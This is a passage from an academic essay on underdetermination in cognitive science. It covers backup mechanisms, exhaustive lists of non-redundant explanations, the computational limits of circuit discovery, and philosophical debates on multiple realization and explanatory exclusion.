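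Both processes may be at work. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured them separately in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Removing ten of the heads that retrieve the name led to 0.97 units of compensation. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. The net response of all the other components contributed 0.51, and a final rescaling step accounted for the rest. The 0.51 could include counterweights that Gupta and colleagues did not classify as suppressors, so it isn't a measure of true backup.

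They also found that large models compensated much less. When the heads they removed had been contributing 0.5 units, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters made up for the whole loss, but one with 12 billion parameters still lost about 0.38. A researcher therefore can't assume that a larger network compensates better, or that a finding about compensation in a small network will apply to a large one.

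Whether a model of cognition should include a backup mechanism depends on what the model has to explain. In explaining how one healthy rat learned to fear a box, Strevens's test lets us leave out the prefrontal pathway that would have compensated for damage. But an explanation of how rats are *able* to learn this has to include the pathway, because they can still learn it after losing the upper hippocampus. The simplest model that fits healthy rats would predict that they can't, so it would be wrong as a causal model. Before researchers delete a seemingly unused part from a model, they need to test what happens when that part is disabled in the animal together with the parts it might replace.

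## What would a complete list of non-redundant explanations require?

A researcher who can recognise idle parts can remove them from the explanations she has, but she may still have overlooked rival explanations. To rule that out, she would need a complete list of the non-redundant explanations. People have produced such lists for a few small systems, and these show what a list for a cognitive capacity would require.

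### Six requirements

1. A defined space of candidates, such as all circuits of at most ten gates. Without some limit the list would never end, as Moore's experiments show.
2. A fixed body of data. New data can remove explanations from the list, but they can also add some, because a part that was idle may turn out to be necessary. A backup pathway becomes necessary once the data include injured animals.
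3. A standard of fit, such as the limits that Prinz and colleagues set for a realistic lobster rhythm.
4. A standard of sameness, so that two descriptions of one mechanism count once.
5. A test that no part is removable. It has to cover groups of parts as well as single parts. If two parts cancel each other's effects, removing either one spoils the fit, but removing both does not.
6. A proof that the search missed nothing in the space.

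The list then contains every model in the space that fits the data and would no longer fit if we removed any of its parts, with equivalent models counted once. If the true mechanism is in the space, the list contains either that mechanism or a version of it without the parts that aren't needed to fit the data. Otherwise, every model on the list may be false.

### Five explanations of one creature

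Suppose a creature can sense three cues, a, b and c, each of which is present (1) or absent (0). It responds to all eight combinations except 011 (b and c without a) and 100 (a alone). We'll consider only explanations in which the creature has a set of detectors and responds whenever at least one of them fires. Each detector fires when certain cues are present or absent.

No detector can depend on a single cue. A detector for the presence of a, for example, would fire at 100, when the creature doesn't respond. A detector could depend on all three cues, but we could always remove one of the three without changing any response. That leaves six detectors with two cues each:

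| Detector | Fires when | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not-a and not-b | 000, 001 |
| 2 | not-b and c | 001, 101 |
| 3 | a and c | 101, 111 |
| 4 | a and b | 111, 110 |
| 5 | b and not-c | 110, 010 |
| 6 | not-a and not-c | 010, 000 |

Each detector shares one combination with the next, and detector 6 shares 000 with detector 1, so the six form a ring. We can use this ring to find every non-redundant set.

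1. Two neighbours on the ring can't both be missing, because nothing would fire at the combination they share.
2. Three neighbours in a row can't all be present, because the two outer ones already cover both of the middle one's combinations, which makes it redundant.
3. Between one missing detector and the next there must therefore be either one or two detectors that are present. This means that each missing detector is two or three places from the next.
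4. These distances have to add up to six, the length of the ring. The only possibilities are 2 + 2 + 2 and 3 + 3.
5. In the first case every other detector is missing, which can happen in two ways: the creature has detectors 1, 3 and 5, or it has 2, 4 and 6.
6. In the second case two opposite detectors are missing, which can happen in three ways: the creature has 2, 3, 5 and 6, or 1, 3, 4 and 6, or 1, 2, 4 and 5.

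Of the 64 possible sets of these detectors, 18 account for all the creature's responses. Five of those 18 are non-redundant, and two of the five have the fewest detectors. Any measure of simplicity that treats the cues alike will rate these two sets equally, because swapping cues b and c turns one into the other.

A researcher who started with all six detectors and removed redundant ones one at a time, until no redundant ones remained, would always find one of the five explanations, but which one would depend on the order of removal. If she chose at random among the redundant detectors at each step, she would end up with one of the four-detector sets a third of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the creature needs at least four detectors.

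We already know the response to every combination, so more behavioural testing of the same kind would not help, but a new kind of data might. If the creature responds more strongly when two detectors fire at once, each four-detector set would produce a strong response to a different pair of combinations. The two smallest sets would both produce equal responses to all six. To tell those two apart, an experimenter could disable whichever detector fires at 000. If that also abolishes the response to 001, the creature has detectors 1, 3 and 5. If it abolishes the response to 010, the creature has detectors 2, 4 and 6.

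### The same problem in sociology and engineering

Quine, who also wrote about underdetermination, helped develop the standard method for finding such sets. *The Logical Minimization* traces the method to a 1956 paper on electrical switching circuits by Edward McCluskey, who built on Quine's work. The method merges combinations that differ in only one cue to find the possible detectors, then selects enough detectors to cover every combination. A scientist wants to know which set is real, whereas an engineer who wants a cheap circuit can use any of the smallest sets the method finds.

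Sociologists and political scientists adopted the method for qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that bring about an outcome. In *Model Ambiguities in Configurational Comparative Research*, Baumgartner and Thiem (2017) argued that the algorithm these researchers used was unsuitable for causal modelling, and that the researchers typically did not know how many models fitted their data. As a result, practically any such study from the previous quarter-century might have reported a conclusion that its data did not support. In one published study of rural sociology, Baumgartner and Thiem found so many equally good models that no causal conclusion was possible. They recommend reporting the full extent of the ambiguity and using algorithms that can reveal it.

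*cna* (Baumgartner and Ambühl) describes software that does this. The software first tests whether single factors are sufficient for an outcome, then pairs, then larger combinations, and skips any combination that contains a smaller one already found sufficient. It then joins the sufficient conditions with "or" in the same way, starting with the shortest statements, and finally removes redundancies from the whole model.

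One of their data sets has five factors, U, D, L, G and E, and two models fit it perfectly. In both models, L occurs exactly when U or D does. In the first, L or G brings about E, so U and D affect E through L. In the second, U, D or G brings about E directly, and L has no effect on E. The data contain every combination that the models allow, so more observations of the same kind could not distinguish the models. An experiment that made L occur while U, D and G were absent could distinguish them, because E would then occur in the first model but not in the second.

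Baumgartner and Ambühl's software also shows how much a list depends on the space of models searched. The software limits the complexity of the models it considers. With the default limit, it quickly found 416 models for one data set. When they let it combine four factors in a single condition instead of three, the number rose to 2,860. Raising the limit further made the number rise sharply, and the search soon failed to finish in a reasonable time. For another data set, the default limit yielded no models, while a higher one yielded two. A researcher who had stopped at the default might have concluded that the data were too noisy to explain.

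Engineers need a similar list when a machine breaks down. In 1987 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave a method for finding every minimal diagnosis of a faulty device. A diagnosis is a set of parts whose failure would explain the fault, and it is minimal if removing any part would leave the fault unexplained. Suppose one reading shows that part A or part B has failed, and another shows that B or C has. The minimal diagnoses are B alone, and A together with C.

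The creature presents the same mathematical problem. It must have detector 1 or 6 to respond to 000, detector 1 or 2 to respond to 001, and so on round the ring. Reiter's method takes one such condition, tries each way of meeting it, and continues until every condition is met, using shortcuts along the way. Two years later, Russell Greiner and two colleagues showed that these shortcuts could make the method miss a diagnosis, and corrected it. The sixth requirement is a proof of completeness because an algorithm that seems to list everything may not do so.

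### Two ways to adapt

Many cells respond to a stimulus and then reset themselves while the stimulus continues, which biologists call adaptation. *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (Ma, Trusina and colleagues, 2009) searched all possible networks of three enzymes for those that adapt. One enzyme receives the input and another gives the output. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on any of the three, including itself, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 networks. In 3,645 of these, no route leads from the input to the output, which leaves 16,038.

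Ma and colleagues simulated each network with 10,000 sets of values for its reactions and found that 395 adapted robustly. All 395 contained at least one of two core arrangements. We can see how these arrangements work from equations much simpler than those for real enzymes. Let I be the input, C the output and B the third enzyme, and let dB/dt and dC/dt be the rates at which B and C change.

- Negative feedback with a buffer: dC/dt = I − B − C and dB/dt = k(C − 1), where k is a small positive number. The output raises B, and B lowers the output. B stops changing only when C is 1.
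- Incoherent feedforward: dB/dt = I − B and dC/dt = I/B − C. The input raises both B and the output, while B lowers the output. B settles at the same level as I, so I/B returns to 1, and so does C.

If the input rises from 2 to 3 and stays there, C rises in both networks and then returns to 1. An experimenter could distinguish the networks by holding C at 2. B would keep rising in the feedback network but stay the same in the feedforward network.

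This list has only two items, as reflected in the title of a commentary by Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009), *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*. It is this short because it counts networks as the same even when some of their connections differ. A stricter standard, which distinguishes networks by all their connections, gives 395 items.

The search also left gaps, because it tried only a sample of the possible reaction rates and couldn't cover networks with four or more enzymes. In 2018 Robyn Araujo and Lance Liotta filled much of the second gap. They proved that a network of any size that adapts perfectly without fine-tuned reaction rates does so through modules of just two types, which generalise the feedback and feedforward arrangements. No search could have established this, because there are infinitely many such networks.

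This success depended on an exact definition of the function and on fixed rules for how the parts behave. In *Topologies for perfect adaptation in gene transcription*, Shi and Tang searched three-node networks of genes that regulate one another. They looked for the same function, but because the networks had different parts, they found a different list of arrangements. Feedback and feedforward could both still produce adaptation, but feedback also required the buffer to activate itself, and feedforward allowed more varied structures.

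Ma and colleagues suggest that there may often be only a few core arrangements that can perform a particular function. If that were true of cognition, a complete list would be a realistic aim. But nobody has an equation for recognising a friend or understanding a joke that is comparable to the requirement that C return to 1. Nobody knows which properties of neurons a model has to include, or how many parts are enough. A brain also uses the same parts for many functions, so separate lists for each function might include mechanisms that could not exist together.

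### Models that are almost as good

Data from people are noisy, so the true model may not fit them best. A researcher might therefore want a list of all the models that fit almost as well as the best one. Statisticians call this list a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If L(m) is the error of model m, and m* is the best model in the space, the set contains every model in the space for which

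L(m) ≤ L(m*) + ε

where ε is the largest shortfall the researcher will accept.

The statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced the name in 2001, gave the example of choosing the best five predictors out of 30. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and many may fit within 1% of the best while differing quite a lot in which variables seem to matter.

Listing the whole set was long impractical for most kinds of model. In 2022 Rui Xin and colleagues published an algorithm that does it for small decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree's score is its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, or end point. The algorithm saves time by ruling out many trees at once. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, and the researcher wants all trees that score 0.15 or less. If a partly built tree already misclassifies 9% of the cases and will have at least seven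 leaves, its final score will be at least 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16. The algorithm can then skip every tree that begins this way without missing any that qualify.

A psychologist could use such an algorithm to find every small tree that predicts people's choices nearly as well as the best one. This would be much better than an automated search that keeps only the best tree. But the trees would be predictive models, and some would probably rely on variables that merely correlate with the causes of a choice. She would also have to choose ε, because noise may exclude the true model if ε is too small, and the list will include many models that qualify only because the standard is low if ε is too large.

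### The cost of a complete search

The number of candidates grows much faster than the size of the system. In Ma and colleagues' scheme, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to connect three enzymes, about 43 million ways to connect four, and about 850 billion ways to connect five. For ten enzymes, the number is 3¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Even a list without redundant explanations can be too long to write down. Suppose an animal has ten separate systems like the creature's, each with its own three cues and its own response. Its behavior then has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 non-redundant explanations, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024 have the fewest detectors. We can describe this list briefly, as five options for each of ten systems, but only because the systems don't interact.

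A clever method might find the right model without trying every candidate. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, examined how far this could help. They imagine a scientist, Dr Conjectura, with a set of observations that contain no errors, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour. She wants a theory that is consistent with all of them and short enough to publish. Rich and colleagues proved four things about her task, both for theories that describe only what a system does and for theories that give its algorithm:

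- With no limit on a theory's length, there are some languages for writing theories in which no algorithm can solve the problem.
- With a limit, an algorithm can always solve it, if only by trying every theory up to that length.
- Even with a limit, and even if every theory in the language describes something that a system could compute quickly, there are languages in which no efficient algorithm can solve it.
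- Once she has a candidate theory, she can check efficiently whether it is consistent with the observations.

An algorithm is efficient here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps for n observations is not efficient. With 100 observations, it would need about 10³⁰ steps, which would take longer than the age of the universe even at a trillion steps per second.

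These results concern the difficulty of finding a theory, which is separate from underdetermination. Rich and colleagues point out that even if we knew that only one acceptable theory was consistent with the data, Dr Conjectura would still face the problem of finding it. Settling for a theory that is consistent with half of the data wouldn't help her either. Compiling a complete list is harder still, since it requires finding every theory and then showing that there are no more.

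Rich and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can replace scientific thinking, and that cognitive scientists should tolerate a wide variety of methods. The first conclusion follows if the procedure must be efficient and work in every case. The second is good advice because it helps scientists avoid neglecting large parts of the space, but having many methods doesn't make it likely that any will succeed.

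The difficulty remains even with complete access to the system. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) considered a neural network whose every connection is known. They asked whether it contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network, either for one input or for all inputs. They proved that both versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for either would also give efficient methods for a large class of famous problems that have no known efficient solution.

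One proof by Adolfi and colleagues uses the clique problem, which is to decide, from a record of who knows whom, whether a group includes k people who all know one another. They turn any such record into a neural network that has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exactly when the answer is yes. To check for four mutual acquaintances, for example, we could look for a circuit of 12 units. Any fast method for finding these circuits would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of units of the smallest.

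Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, showed that counting the sufficient circuits, or only the minimal ones, is intractable too. This matters for a complete list because anyone who had the list could count its items. Testing for backups is also hard in general, because checking whether a behaviour would survive the loss of any k parts out of a set may require trying a vast number of combinations. But the test is feasible for a small set, such as ten suspected backups.

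Finding a sufficient circuit is easier if we don't require every part to be necessary. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one part that we know we can't remove. We can find one by removing units from the whole network in any order until its output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the last unit removed was necessary to it, though the other units may or may not be. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits, which remove one component at a time, give interesting results because they are well suited to this easier task. This would also explain why the circuits these methods find often contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs the researchers didn't test.

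All these are worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works on every possible case, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that certain well-known problems have no efficient solution. Many cases may still be easy. Computers routinely solve large instances of some NP-hard problems, and Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate some questions about circuits into one of those problems and use existing software. Brains and trained networks may also have a structure that makes the search easier than in the networks built for the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but think the evidence so far is against it for trained networks.

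The results also don't rule out complete lists for small systems, or proofs about large ones. Araujo and Liotta found a property that every adapting network must have, and they did so without examining networks one by one. If cognitive scientists ever obtain a complete list for a capacity as complex as memory or language, it will probably come from a theorem like this rather than from a search.

### Is the true mechanism in the space?

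The creature may instead respond by default and have two detectors that stop it, one for 011 and one for 100. This model fits the same data and has no removable part, but it was not on the list of five because we had assumed that detectors could only trigger a response. Our proof that the list was complete was correct, but only for the space of models we had chosen.

Van Fraassen made a general objection of this kind in 1989 to scientists' frequent inference that the best available explanation is true. That explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. To be entitled to believe it, scientists need some reason to think that the lot contains the truth, and comparing the explanations with one another can't provide one.

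A complete search of a badly chosen space makes it easy to overlook that the true model may lie outside it. Suppose a researcher has five models and gives each a 10% chance of being true, which leaves a 50% chance that none of them is. An experiment refutes four of them and gives exactly the result the fifth predicted. If she forgets about unlisted models, she will be certain of the fifth. But if unlisted models would have produced that result 40% of the time, the fifth model's probability is only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 33%.

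Van Fraassen accepts that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have, but not that they have any special ability to think of true ones. The philosopher Peter Lipton replied that this position is unstable, because scientists need mostly true background theories to rank theories reliably, and they had to think of those background theories too. This is a reasonable defence of mature sciences such as chemistry. It helps less with cognition, because psychologists also disagree about the background theories, including which parts of a brain matter and what, if anything, they represent.

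We sometimes know that the space contains the true explanation. An engineer may have a specification guaranteeing that the XOR box contains one of two circuits, and a researcher who has trained a neural network knows every part it contains. The objection applies only when researchers limit the space out of habit or convenience. It applies to most models of cognition, since psychologists usually choose a family of models because they know how to fit it to data.

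According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both account for all the known facts, and that there may be a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Kyle Stanford supports a similar claim with the history of science. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, Newton's, and then today's. At each stage, the evidence that supported the accepted theory also supported later ones that nobody had yet imagined. He infers that our best theories probably have unimagined rivals too. These rivals need only fit the evidence that scientists have when they decide whether to believe a theory, not all possible evidence.

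The argument has many critics, and Stanford accepts that the historical record is fallible evidence. One objection is that scientists' past failures to think of alternatives may be a poor guide to the present, when there are far more scientists and computers can generate millions of hypotheses. But the argument seems stronger for cognition than for mechanics, since automated searches have already found models of reward learning that psychologists had missed. Those searches could find only models that their programming language could express, and that language might not be able to express a mechanism that depends on, say, the chemistry of glia.

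Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger draw a more hopeful conclusion from the limits of imagination. In 2015 they argued that if scientists look hard for an alternative to a theory and don't find one, this is evidence that the theory is adequate. Their reasoning, which they call the no-alternatives argument, has three main steps:

1. We don't know how many alternatives to the theory exist, and there may be few or none.
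2. Scientists are more likely to find no alternative if few exist than if many do, so their failure is evidence that there are few.
3. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that the theory is the right one.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a theory has no alternatives, in which case it is 90% likely to be right. Otherwise it has several, and is 20% likely to be right. Its overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%. If scientists would miss existing alternatives 40% of the time, then finding none raises the chance that there are none to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 38%, and the theory's probability to about 47%. But if the problem is so hard that they would miss them 95% of the time, the theory's probability rises by less than one percentage point.

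The argument is valid, but its strength depends on how good scientists are at finding alternatives, which Stanford's history calls into question. Exhaustive search can help. If a search is certain to find any rival within a space, then finding none proves that the space contains none, but it doesn't rule out rivals outside that space.

The no-alternatives argument faces a more basic difficulty with models of cognition, because its first step requires a real chance that there are few alternatives or none. Psychologists have already built rivals to their models of imagery, memory search and choice that the behavioural data could not distinguish from the originals, so those models don't meet this requirement. The argument could apply to a model that had survived recordings and interventions as well as behavioural tests, if many people had then tried and failed to build a rival that passed them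 all.

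## Would knowing that one explanation on the list is true settle how cognition works?

Suppose researchers had a complete list of the non-redundant explanations of some capacity and could prove that one of them was true. They would then know a disjunction, a statement of the form "A or B or C". This would tell them little about the mechanism if the explanations had nothing in common, but a great deal if they differed only in detail. There may also be no single true explanation, because different individuals may use different mechanisms.

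### Two meanings of "A or B"

"Rats do this task by mechanism A or mechanism B" may mean that all rats use the same mechanism and we don't know which, in which case an experiment on a few rats could settle the question. It may also mean that some rats use A and the rest use B. The statement is then a finding about rats, and it stays true however much we learn.

Averages over a group can't show whether individuals use different mechanisms, each switches between mechanisms, or all use the same one. Suppose that in a test, mechanism A makes a rat turn left and mechanism B makes it turn right. Twenty rats get ten trials each and turn left on 100 of the 200 trials. If ten rats always turned left and ten always turned right, the rats probably use different mechanisms. If every rat turned left about half the time, each may switch between A and B, or they may all use some other mechanism. The order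 of the turns would help, since a rat that switches only occasionally will produce long runs in each direction. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks trained* points out that most studies treat differences between individuals as noise and average them out. It also cites experiments in which mice changed their decision strategy within a single session.

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* looked for such differences directly in rats that had to accumulate different evidence depending on the context. The researchers first proved that every network that performs this task uses one or more of three mechanisms, under assumptions supported by data from monkeys and rats. For example, a brain could weaken the signals that carry irrelevant evidence, or let them arrive at full strength but leave them out of the running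 total. Existing recordings were compatible with every possible combination of the mechanisms. The researchers then trained many rats and found that the animals differed substantially in behaviour and neural activity, though all performed well.

The theory had also predicted a specific link between the behavioural and neural differences, and the data strongly supported it. This is good evidence that the rats used different solutions, because random errors in two separate measurements would not usually agree. But an animal can combine the solutions, so "A or B" was too crude a description of these rats.

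Differences in performance alone are weaker evidence. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, seven mice took very different amounts of time to reach expert performance when their responses earned rewards. Probe tests without rewards showed that they had learned the task at nearly the same rate. A model closely reproduced the individual learning curves by varying only how strongly the animals' knowledge drove their decisions. Someone who had seen only the rewarded trials might have concluded that the mice learned in different ways.

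Separately trained networks show which solutions a task permits, but animals may not use all of them. The 50 models of the fly's visual system fell into three clusters, and the T4c neuron had the same preference as in real flies in only one of them. The clusters reflected what the modellers didn't know, not three types of fly. Animals of one species share genes and a course of development, which may lead them all to the same solution even when networks trained from random starting points reach several.

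### What the listed explanations share

A researcher who doesn't know which explanation is true can still believe whatever they all imply. For the creature with three cues, this is almost nothing. Each detector belongs to exactly three of the five explanations, so none belongs to all of them. All five imply that the creature has detector 1 or detector 2, but this only restates that it responds to 001. If we assume that the creature works by detectors of this kind and has no redundant ones, its behaviour implies that one of the five explanations is true. Each of the five also implies the behaviour. Knowing that one of them is true therefore tells us nothing about the mechanism beyond what we had already observed or assumed.

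Causal graphs that fit the same correlations can have much more in common. Suppose that observations of five brain regions, under the usual assumptions about loops and hidden causes, leave two graphs:

- Graph 1: U → X → Z ← Y, and Z → W
- Graph 2: U ← X → Z ← Y, and Z → W

The correlations establish that X and Y both affect Z. They also establish that Z affects W, because an arrow from W to Z would make W independent of X, and the two are correlated. Only the direction of the arrow between U and X remains open. An experimenter can list what would change if she set each variable:

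| Variable she sets | What changes in Graph 1 | What changes in Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U | X, Z and W | Nothing |
| X | Z and W | U, Z and W |
| Y | Z and W | Z and W |
| Z | W | W |
| W | Nothing | Nothing |

She already knows the effects of setting Y, Z and W, and most of the effects of setting X. She also knows that setting U would settle the rest. In this case, knowing that either Graph 1 or Graph 2 is true means knowing a lot about the mechanism.

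Explanations may also share a causal feature without sharing any part. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued that if every mechanism on a list performs its function through the same causal feature, we can identify the function with that feature, and the variety no longer matters. The lobster networks come close to this, since most of them work in broadly the same way, whatever the strengths of their synapses. Rosenberg, another philosopher of science, replies that multiple realization in nature usually involves differences that do matter causally. Natural selection acts on what a mechanism achieves, so it can preserve mechanisms that achieve the same thing in different ways. Researchers can check whether the mechanisms on a particular list share a causal feature by comparing them, and Shapiro's argument gives them a good reason to do so before they treat a long list as a failure.

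### Does a disjunction explain anything?

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash has many causes, among them an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has causes of its own. Someone can explain an event without naming any of its causes, by saying that its history contains an event of a certain kind or that it doesn't contain one, as when she explains that a secret agent was present at a politician's death by coincidence.

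Lewis held that a statement carries explanatory information if it rules out at least some hypotheses about the causal history, though he did not think all such information was equally valuable. He defended even the doctor in the old joke who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor's statement rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug.

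By this test, a disjunction can explain. "The box contains Circuit 1 or Circuit 2" rules out a memory that stores the four answers and looks them up, and it explains more than a hundred-member disjunction that includes such a memory. Strevens would be stricter, since he rejects "a rock or a sonic boom struck the window" as an explanation. Lewis can agree that the window claim is a poor explanation but still hold that it gives some information. Lewis's view seems more useful to a researcher with a list, because she can ask what her list rules out without first deciding whether it counts as an explanation.

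Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim disagreed about general laws, rather than the particular events that concerned Lewis. Pain may depend on one neural mechanism in humans, another in reptiles and something else in hypothetical Martians. Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* that psychology therefore does not reduce to physics. He thought that pain can appear in the laws of psychology, but that "the human mechanism or the reptile mechanism or the Martian mechanism" is too mixed to be a scientific kind, meaning a category that can appear in a law.

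Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, replied to Fodor that if pain occurs exactly when one of these mechanisms is active, and the disjunction of the mechanisms is unfit for laws, then pain should be unfit too. He compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of samples of jade have all been green, but we then learn that every one was jadeite. They are all positive instances of "jade is green", but they give us no reason to expect the next piece of nephrite to be green. Philosophers would say the statement is not projectible, meaning that its observed cases don't support predictions about unobserved ones.

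Kim also showed what would go wrong if we let observations confirm any disjunction we liked. With snow as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. We observe many pieces of jadeite, all green, which confirms "all jadeite is green".
2. Every piece is also a positive instance of "everything that is jadeite or snow is green".
3. If the pieces confirm that statement as well, they confirm what it implies, including "all snow is green".

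A category defined with "or" doesn't support predictions from one part to another when the things it joins are not relevantly similar. "African emeralds or non-African emeralds" avoids this problem because it is just a long name for emeralds, so finding green ones in Africa does support a prediction about those elsewhere. Kim concluded that a law of pain confirmed in humans, such as "sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety", need not hold for creatures with a different physical structure. If so, psychology would split into separate theories for different kinds of structure, just as there is a theory of jadeite and a theory of nephrite but none of jade.

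McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that multiple realizability disqualifies psychological kinds from science. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, observes that Fodor wavers between an epistemological claim, that we can't discover or state psychological laws in physical terms, and a metaphysical claim, that the laws themselves are independent of physical ones. Most psychologists need only the epistemological claim, which is compatible with Kim's view that psychological regularities hold because of physical ones. A reductionist could also identify pain with the disjunction of its physical realizers. Putnam dismissed this idea in 1967 without giving a reason, and Jaworski, in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, finds later arguments against it often unsatisfactory.

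Suppose a laboratory finds that a drug slows down 20 rats, all of which happen to use mechanism A. As Kim would warn, the result gives little reason to expect the same effect in rats that use B. But the laboratory can expect both groups to choose correctly on new trials, because it trained all the rats until they did, though it never trained them to react alike to a drug. Training and natural selection make different mechanisms alike in certain respects, and generalisations about those respects can be projectible even when the mechanisms have nothing else in common. "Rats that use A or B" may therefore serve as a kind for some laws and not for others, and an experimenter can find out which by testing both groups.

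### Can several explanations be true together?

*Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (Kim, 1990) defends a principle of explanatory exclusion, by which no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) traces this principle to a similar one about causes. If a physical event in someone's brain is enough to make him climb a ladder, a second, independent cause is unnecessary, and so is any explanation that cites it.

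The principle gives the right result for a box with only one circuit in it. Circuits 1 and 2 each offer a complete explanation of the output, and neither depends on the other, so at most one of the explanations is true. But a box might contain both circuits, each connected to the output. The creature with detectors 2, 3, 5 and 6 is in this position whenever cues a and c are present without b, because detectors 2 and 3 both fire and either would have been enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Kim usually made an exception for it. The full explanation then includes both detectors, so the principle can't be used to infer that only one of two listed mechanisms is present. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests for a similar possibility in language models, where separate parts of a set of neurons might each be able to perform the whole function alone.

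Explanations at different levels of detail are not independent. A psychologist may explain how people recognise a rotated object by saying that they rotate a mental image, while a neuroscientist may describe the neural activity that carries out the rotation. Kim originally allowed both explanations, because the psychological one depends on the neural one.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a causal model that abstracts from the circuit's details and approximates its output to within a stated error, η. Every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and changing the level of detail gives others, so several interpretations can be true of one circuit without conflict. Two models are rivals only if they can't both be abstractions of the same circuit. Sutter and colleagues showed that this test is useful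 only with some limit on what counts as an abstraction.

Kim later took a stricter view of causes, on which a mental event that merely depends on a sufficient physical cause contributes nothing of its own. Dwayne Moore argues that explanations should follow the same rule, so a complete physical explanation makes even the explanations that depend on it unnecessary. If changes in neural connections completely explain why someone fell asleep, we don't need to add that she was tired. Moore uses this argument against philosophers who identify mental events with physical ones but keep separate mental concepts. He thinks philosophers who reject that identification can still show that mental explanations are necessary.

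This rule seems too strong. A complete account in terms of atoms would make the neural explanation unnecessary too, along with every model on a cognitive scientist's list. Such an account would entail that the person fell asleep, but we couldn't learn from it alone which changes would have made no difference. "She was tired" gives some of this information, since she would also have fallen asleep if she had been equally tired with a slightly different pattern of neural activity. In *Causas Excludentes*, Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend Kim's original principle in a way that is compatible with this. They distinguish properties that cause an event from properties that are only relevant to explaining it, and they put mental properties in the second group when the event is physical.

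Some critics of Kim's exclusion principle reply that the psychologist and the neuroscientist explain different things, such as why a person raised her arm and why her muscles contracted. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, judge that no standard version of this reply entirely succeeds. Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, objects that Kim's principle relies on an implausible way of counting explanations, and proposes a far weaker principle. A researcher with a list of models can leave much of this dispute to philosophers. If her models describe the same system at different levels, she needs to check that they fit together. If they describe different parts or effects at the same level, she needs to run an experiment.

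### Which one is true?

Suppose two pathways in a patient's brain, P and Q, are both active whenever she names an object. In the first model, P produces the names and Q has no effect on naming. In the second, the roles are reversed. Both models fit all her answers, response times and scans. She has a tumour, and a surgeon can reach it by cutting through either pathway. The first model predicts that cutting P will leave her unable to name things, and the second predicts that cutting Q will.

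On one view, there is a fact about which model is true, though we may never know it. The case supports this view. If the patient dies in an accident before the operation and nobody can examine her brain, no future observation will decide between the models, but it would still have made a difference which pathway the surgeon cut. The possibility that we will never know is no reason to stop looking, though. Surgeons can keep a patient awake, briefly disrupt part of her brain with an electric current, and check whether she can still name pictures.

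Harnad gives a second answer in *On the “Easy Problem” (EP) vs. the “Hard Problem” (HP) of Cognitive Science*. He argues that once we have explained all the data, it makes no difference which explanation is true, because science reduces uncertainty without reaching certainty. He compares causal explanation to sorting mushrooms. We need only enough features to sort them correctly, and we look for more when we find a new mushroom that those features can't sort.

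By "all the data", Harnad probably means everything that anyone could observe. In that case the operation would distinguish the models, and he would tell us to keep testing. If he means only the data so far, the patient is a counterexample, because the difference between the models matters a great deal to her. His answer also doesn't support a psychologist who stops testing because two models of one small task fit equally well. In *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, he compared such models to laws of motion that cover only some objects in some situations.

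The case also raises the question of whether Harnad's T3 standard, which requires a model to match everything people can do, includes what people can do after a brain injury. If it does, a successful model has to lose and keep the same abilities when damaged as people do, and this would require some resemblance to the structure of the brain. If T3 covers only healthy people, both models of the patient could pass, and at least one of them would mislead her surgeon.

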